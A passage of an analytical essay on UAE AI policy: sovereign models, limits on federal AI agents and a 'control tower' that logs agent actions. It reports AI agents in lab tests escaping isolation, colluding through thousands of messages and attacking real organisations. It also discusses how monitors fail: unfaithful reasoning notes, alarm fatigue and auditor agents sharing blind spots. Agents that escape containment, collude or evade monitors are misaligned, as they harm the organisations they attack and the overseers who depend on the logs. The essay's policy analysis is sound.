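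Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, advised institutions to choose a few low-risk uses they could expand, and to stop running many small experiments that have little effect. This is good advice for a ministry, which might use AI to sort letters before letting it decide who receives benefits. But the ministry would learn little from good results with letters about how the system would handle benefits. And a low-risk use does not make the underlying model low-risk, since another customer could ask it to write malicious software.

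### How many sessions were about catastrophe

Session titles give a rough measure of the organisers' interest in AI risk. Eleven titles from 2024 contain "AI" or "ChatGPT", counting the programme from 11 February to the first sessions of 13 February, LeCun's listed sessions, and the conversations with Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp. Of these, only "Will AI Lead Us to Our End?" is clearly about a catastrophe, though "AI: Lifeline or Landmine?" could be too. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of catastrophic AI risk, was the guest at both.

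None of the seven 2026 AI Forum sessions that WAM names has a title about catastrophic risk, and neither does "Where Is AI Heading?". Both counts are incomplete, since the World Governments Summit held more than 120 sessions and workshops in 2024 alone. A session can also discuss risk without mentioning it in the title, as when Altman proposed an agency to oversee superintelligence during "A Conversation with the Founder of ChatGPT".

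### The case for sovereign AI, and its effect on safety

Sovereign AI makes most sense as insurance against losing access to foreign systems. Krishna said a country could use foreign systems but also needed some under its full control, "so that nobody can turn it off". In July 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner, Nayara Energy, from its own email and data after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company, and restored the service only after Nayara went to court. A health service that relied on one foreign model could also lose access while patients were waiting for care.

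Another argument is cultural. Delegates at the 2024 roundtable said Spanish made up only 2 per cent of the material used to train language models. Estonian has about a million speakers, so foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve them well.

The effects on safety depend on what a country actually owns:

| What the country controls | What it still needs from abroad | Effect on a safety agreement |
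|---|---|---|
| A data centre running a foreign company's model | The model and the chips | Little change in the number of developers |
| Its own copy of an open model | Chips and newer versions of the model | The original developer cannot recall the copy |
| A model it trained itself | Chips, and sometimes a foreign cloud service | One more developer has to accept the limits |

Huang told Al Olama that a national model was "not that costly". That is true of adapting an open model, and even of training a good one, though the most advanced models cost far more. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute used about 7 million hours of chip time to train Falcon 180B, released in 2023. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million. A national model can still bring only partial independence, since the institute trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud.

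A common limit is harder to keep when there are more developers. Suppose governments agree to ban a dangerous kind of training, and each developer has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of developers. That is 77 per cent with five developers, 36 per cent with 20 and 8 per cent with 50. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since one visible breach would tempt others to follow and good inspections would discourage cheating.

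The calculation overstates the danger from most national models, which are too far behind the frontier to break such a ban. A limit on the most capable systems has to bind only the developers who can build them. But as training gets cheaper, many more governments may be able to build them.

Having only a few developers is dangerous too. A fault in one widely used model would affect many countries at once, and its owner could gain great political power. Governments with their own specialists can also test foreign models instead of trusting the labs' claims. But a government that owns a model may treat it as a strategic asset and refuse to admit inspectors.

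The 2024 delegates offered a possible compromise when they said the world needed only a few foundation models, which each country could adapt to its own languages. An international body could inspect a few base models much more easily than a hundred. It would still have to check the adapted versions, because a little further training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

Nearly all of these countries would still depend on foreign chips. That limits their sovereignty, but exporting governments could make safety inspections a condition of sale. In Dubai, Huang advised building the infrastructure "as fast as you can", and no such condition appears in the published accounts.

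## The minister's position in late 2026: no slowdown, but limits on AI agents

In the autumn of 2026 Al Olama rejected calls to slow AI development, but he asked governments to set a deadline for global rules, beginning with weapons that can decide on their own to kill. He also said that the federal government's AI agents may not make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, and that the agent control tower logs what they do. He said much less about how frontier labs should train their models.

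### The break-ins and the calls to slow down

The calls followed a series of break-ins by the labs' agents. In the first to become public, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September after its agents probed American government websites.

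In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Altman told Time it was "a good time to slow down", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to coordinate slowdowns when needed. Amodei also wanted a slower pace, but only as long as the frontier companies stayed ahead of China. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates disagreed and said companies could add safety features without slowing down.

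Another senior Emirati official doubted that calls for a slowdown would have any effect. "Nobody is going to slow down," said Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, on 6 October. Al Bannai also runs the Abu Dhabi council that oversees the developer of the Falcon models. He thought a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wanted independent reviews and common benchmarks, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026).

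### September and early October: no brakes

At a technology event in Dubai on 21 September, Al Olama said that too much attention to regulation could hide AI's practical benefits, according to Khaleej Times. He wanted more demonstrations of what AI could do for people. He added that those who fear AI may already use algorithms every day without noticing. That is true, but people who use algorithms for film recommendations can still have good reason to fear an AI agent that breaks into computers.

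He advised established companies such as the airline Emirates to keep innovating but take "calculated risks", because they had reputations to protect. A frontier lab with a model more capable than any before it has no equivalent of the decades of flight records from which an airline can calculate many of its risks.

In early October he told the American channel CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop progress. According to Al Bayan's Arabic account of the interview, he found the global debate dangerously pessimistic and described his country's attitude as cautious optimism. He had recommended the same attitude at the UN in July, according to The National's *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026).

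Asked about the recent breaches, he told CNBC that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do and how much effect they had. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out doom scenarios. Al Bayan's account does not give his evidence. A month later, at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, Altman claimed that since the start of the year AI had become generally smarter than the best scientists, according to Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026). Altman sells AI, so he has a reason to overstate its abilities. The breaches are better evidence of those abilities than his claim, because they embarrassed the companies that disclosed them and METR independently examined the largest one.

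Al Olama also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs". He said the word made them sound like non-profits working for the public good, when they were businesses seeking revenue. In his view, the debate should have been about how to hold them accountable rather than whether the technology was dangerous.

His complaint about the word is fair, although OpenAI did begin as a non-profit. But the two questions are hard to separate. A company whose product could shut down a hospital needs far more supervision than one whose product can at worst waste a customer's time, so governments have to judge the danger before they can decide what accountability should involve.

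He told CNBC that the UAE already had proactive rules that kept AI under control without restricting innovation, and that no other country had such rules. Al Bayan's account does not name the rules. The national AI charter is non-binding and the country has no comprehensive AI law, so it is unclear which rules he meant.

### "Tyranny" and the spread of AI

Around the same time, Al Olama explained on a Microsoft programme what he meant by the "tyranny of technology", a danger he had also raised at the UN. He said AI was changing from a tool people use into systems that can reason, decide and act, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات ومايكروسوفت.. شراكة 25 عاماً تقود التحول الذكي*. He said one way to reduce the danger was to avoid concentrating AI in a single company or region, and mentioned the UAE's investments in Africa and Latin America as a contribution.

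Spreading AI more widely makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also means that more people can make a serious mistake, as the minister acknowledged on 14 October. He expected countries to build their own models so that they would not be "at the mercy of a company". The National reported him as saying that if everyone could deploy AI in their own way, there would be "a lot more avenues of things going off the rails", although each country would understand its own tools and be responsible for them. This fairly summarises the trade-off in sovereign AI, but he did not say how a country would answer to its neighbours if its model harmed them.

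### 14 October: a deadline, starting with weapons

Al Olama made his most detailed remarks on 14 October, on a panel called "Trust Test for Agentic AI" at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. He said there was no point in debating whether to slow AI down or speed it up, because "that train has left the station". As evidence, he cited Trump's determination not to lose a race with China, according to Khaleej Times.

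His remark was a prediction about what governments and companies will do, so it cannot show that a slowdown would be wrong. It was also too sweeping, since OpenAI had paused some of its training only weeks earlier. But he had good reason to doubt that OpenAI's rivals would stop too.

He wanted governments to agree first on the most extreme risks and to set a firm deadline. Autonomous weapons topped his list. He said there was little disagreement that machines should not decide to kill, yet the United States, Russia and China had not agreed to prevent this. His explanation was that a country that accepts limits is worse off if its adversary refuses them.

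A deadline does not remove that disadvantage. Suppose two countries would both prefer that neither had autonomous weapons, but each would build them if it expected the other to. A treaty with inspections could work, because it would let them check on each other. If each would rather have the weapons whatever the other did, the treaty would also need penalties. In either case, a drone that waits for a human order can look the same to inspectors as one that does not. The difference may lie in its software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

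In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026. When Al Olama spoke, less than three months of 2026 remained, and he said there was still no consensus. Published reports of his remarks don't mention a new deadline. The UAE would have to accept limits too, since Abu Dhabi's state-owned defence group EDGE makes armed drones.

According to Khaleej Times, he supported his case for a deadline by saying that warnings about "ChatGPT-2" being too dangerous to release came in the early 2020s. The model was GPT-2, and the warnings came in 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version that February for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it in November. The earlier date strengthens his complaint, because it means that governments had talked for seven years without agreeing on rules. But sceptics often cite GPT-2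 as evidence that labs give false alarms, since the full release did not cause the harm OpenAI had feared.

Al Olama also said that fear comes from not understanding a technology, and described the UAE's efforts to educate people. A programme to train a million "super prompters" was due to finish that month, and on the country's annual AI Day every resident receives a text message with a suggested prompt. Education can remove some fears, but a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for the July petition, since the people who signed it worked at AI companies.

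### November: expansion at home

On 3 November Khaleej Times reported that Al Olama expected AI companies to merge into a few large ones, each leading a field such as life sciences or insurance. That would fit badly with his wish to avoid concentrating control of AI. He said he was confident about the long term because the size of the UAE's economy and its mix of people would make AI an "enabler" there.

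He also announced plans to classify data centres as critical infrastructure and to protect them during conflicts. He said some politicians in other countries had lost elections over investment in data centres, whereas the UAE was "doubling down". As he described them, the new standards cover attacks on the buildings, not what companies train inside them.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run agents. Al Olama leads the part of the project that built the platform, according to the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm. He said the platform would help government bodies develop agents faster.

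The same week, another minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, represented the UAE at an AI safety summit in Barbados that Guterres co-chaired. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that she spoke about languages, cultural heritage and education. It does not mention a deadline or autonomous weapons. The report may be incomplete, but the summit was an obvious place to press for what Al Olama had proposed six weeks earlier.

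### How the 50 per cent target works

The limits on agents are part of the plan to move half of the federal government's work to them within two years. Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan in April and said its purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May, the Cabinet made the target "at least 50 per cent", according to the office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Neither announcement mentions excluded services, a rule on livelihoods or a control tower.

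In October, Al Olama said officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30 per cent, "so we're not even looking at them", according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

To reach 50 per cent overall, the government must hand over 50 of every 70 eligible services, or about 71 per cent. That leaves some room, but perhaps not much, because a service that can tolerate "some" AI may not be suitable for an agent to run. If a third of the eligible services were suitable only for an agent that drafts documents for an official, about 47 per cent of all services would remain. The government would then have to miss its target, count the drafts as automation or accept more risk. Ministers whose assessments depend on the speed of adoption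 would find it hard to accept missing the target.

It is also unclear when officials did the mapping. Al Olama said it was the reason for choosing 50 per cent. But some weeks after the April announcement, Al Gergawi told the prime minister that his team had begun identifying what a 50 per cent shift would require, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. Both accounts can be true, but if the target came before the mapping, officials had a reason to find that at least half of the services were safe.

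The November strategy adds a target to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent, according to Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap*. This may mean a 90 per cent cut in errors, for example from 5 per cent of cases to 0.5 per cent, since an office that is already right 95 per cent of the time cannot become 90 per cent more accurate. The government would need to say which errors it counts, because a misspelt name is much less serious than a wrongly refused permit.

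Al Olama said that the success of the Microsoft programme should not depend on the number of agents, and that the aim was to get the most value from the fewest of them. This is sensible, because more agents take more work to manage, but the headline target measures how much of the government uses agents, not how well they work.

### Renewing a passport and cancelling a work permit

Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable task. According to Al Bayan, an agent in the UAE could do this before the holder asks. It might find a passport that expires in six months, check the holder's identity and photograph, request the fee and order the new booklet.

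If the agent handled 100,000 renewals and made a mistake in 0.5 per cent of them, 500 people would be affected. Most would get their passport late or with an error that the office could correct. A wrong refusal could be worse, because someone who travels for work might lose a contract. The office could reduce this risk by letting the agent approve only clear cases and send the rest to an official. It would also have to check a sample of the approvals, in case the agent had given a passport to an impostor.

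Al Olama did not name an excluded service in the published accounts, but cancelling a foreign worker's permit would probably be one. An employer might report that a worker has abandoned the job, while the worker says the employer stopped paying. If an agent accepted the employer's report and cancelled the permit, the worker could lose both an income and the right to stay in the country. At the same error rate, 50 people would wrongly lose their jobs in every 10,000 decisions, and they might not get them back even if they won an appeal months later.

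The rule on livelihoods forbids an agent to make that decision, but it is less clear whether an agent could prepare it. Al Bayan reports Al Olama as saying that agents cannot have full authority over decisions that shape people's lives, which leaves room for partial authority. An official who had to sign 200 prepared decisions in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read the worker's side, so the agent would in effect decide. To prevent this, the government could require officials to read the evidence before they see the agent's recommendation.

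The tax-auditing agent that the government launched in May is a harder case. It reviews data to make audits faster, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). An error could lead to a fine that ruins a small shop, though the agent may still comply with the rule if an official makes the final decision. Another of the May agents helps with government purchasing, and a supplier's employees can lose their jobs if it loses a contract. The published accounts do not define "livelihood", but if the word covers every indirect effect, the rule would exclude far more than 30 per cent of services.

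The rule may also be temporary. Al Olama said it applied "especially at this point, because we don't know the true capabilities of technology", which is a reason to change it as evidence improves. Officials could earn more trust by saying in advance what evidence they would require before changing it.

### What the control tower can and cannot do

Al Olama said the control tower logs every action and "thought" of the agents connected to it, and that people and other agents continuously audit the logs. The aim is to notice unexpected behaviour and deal with it at once, according to Sky News Arabia, whose head of business news moderated the panel.

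A complete log would help auditors investigate mistakes, because without it they might have only the complaint. If an agent sent a passport to the wrong address, they could use the log to find out whether it had read an old record or misread a new one. They could then look for other people affected by the same fault.

The "thoughts", presumably the notes that many language models write before they act, are less reliable evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in these notes. Some companies also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. An auditor should therefore check what an agent did and not rely on its explanation.

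The number of records is another difficulty. Suppose federal agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An auditing agent catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The human auditors would have to check about 1,010 alarms a day to find nine or ten real problems, and they might stop taking the alarms seriously. If the auditing agent used the same model as the agents it checked, it could also miss the same problems they do. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to stop auditors and agents from exchanging messages freely, since the agents in that attack cooperated even though their developers had tried to isolate them.

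Logging an action does not necessarily prevent it, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the tower can block an agent before it acts. Al Bannai described a separate product, AgentGuard, that an Abu Dhabi research centre is developing to stop agents from doing things they should not. He admitted that it would not cover every case but called it "better than nothing".

The tower covers only federal agents. The National quotes Al Olama as saying that "every agent [in the country]" must connect, but the newspaper added the words in brackets, and he had just described the tower as federal. Abu Dhabi has its own programme. *Abu Dhabi aims to become the world's first fully AI-powered government* (Emirates 24/7, 2026) reports more than 100 uses of AI in over 40 of the emirate's government bodies. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that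 the emirate is also working with OpenAI to cut some processing times from days to minutes. Abu Dhabi may have its own controls, but no published account connects its agents to the federal tower.

It is also uncertain who promised that the institution that deploys an agent will be responsible if the agent harms a citizen. Gulf News attributes the promise to Al Olama, but WAM (2026) attributes almost the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy, who was on the same panel. Doumba is the more probable speaker, because WAM, an Emirati state agency, would be unlikely to credit a foreign guest with its own minister's promise.

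The description of the tower comes from the government, mostly from the minister. No published account cites a technical document or an outside audit. Al Bannai's principle is that whoever builds a system should not be the only one to declare it safe. That applies to Al Olama too, because he leads the work on the platform for the agents and chairs the authority that sets federal standards for AI. The government could meet the principle by letting outside specialists test the tower with agents that deliberately misbehave, then publishing how many the tower caught.

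### Whether the position is consistent

Al Olama can call for a deadline and still refuse to slow AI down, because a ban on weapons that decide to kill would restrict only one use of AI. A company could obey it while training larger models as fast as before. He made a similar distinction in April 2025. According to Zawya's *‘UAE’s AI ethos is acceleration’* (2025), he described the UAE's ethos as "acceleration" and explained that he meant using AI faster while still regulating it.

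He has combined urgency with reluctance before. The National's *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023) carried his warning in its headline seven weeks before he told the printing press story at the Fortune forum.

His remarks about danger are harder to reconcile. In early October he said people exaggerated what AI could do, but on 14 October he warned that once AI "exits the sandbox and goes and harms people", it would take a long time to regain the public's trust. OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test environment in July and attacked a company's computers. He may have thought that this did not count as harming people, but the same failure could have affected a hospital.

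The two remarks are consistent if he fears a serious accident but does not expect AI to destroy humanity. On this reading, much of the harm from an accident would come afterwards, when frightened people refused to use AI and lost its benefits. This fits his opportunity-first view, in which limits on agents protect people and keep them willing to accept more agents. In May he had warned that governments slow to adopt agents would face a "widening capability gap", as Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reported.

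Even on this reading, two of his claims conflict. He said people greatly exaggerate AI's abilities, but he justified the rule on livelihoods by saying nobody knows what those abilities are. He could reply that the boldest claims are wrong even though the exact limits are unknown. But if uncertainty is a good reason to keep an agent away from work permits, it is also a reason for caution when a lab trains a more capable model, which could affect far more people.

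His practical answer to this is that the UAE controls its own services but not American or Chinese labs. That explains why the UAE might not stop by itself, but not why he would decline to support a joint slowdown when some of the labs' leaders were asking for one.

In 2023 the minister wanted oversight of AI as rigorous as the checks on enriched uranium. In the published accounts of his remarks in autumn 2026, he does not ask for inspectors, for safety tests before a lab continues training, or for a rule on when it must stop. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a lab's own test. Accountability might make companies more careful, but he did not say who would enforce it or whether it would begin before anyone was harmed. The UAE could start with the labs that depend on it. It finances OpenAI through MGX and is building a large data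 centre for the company, and in return it could ask to see OpenAI's safety tests and incident reports.
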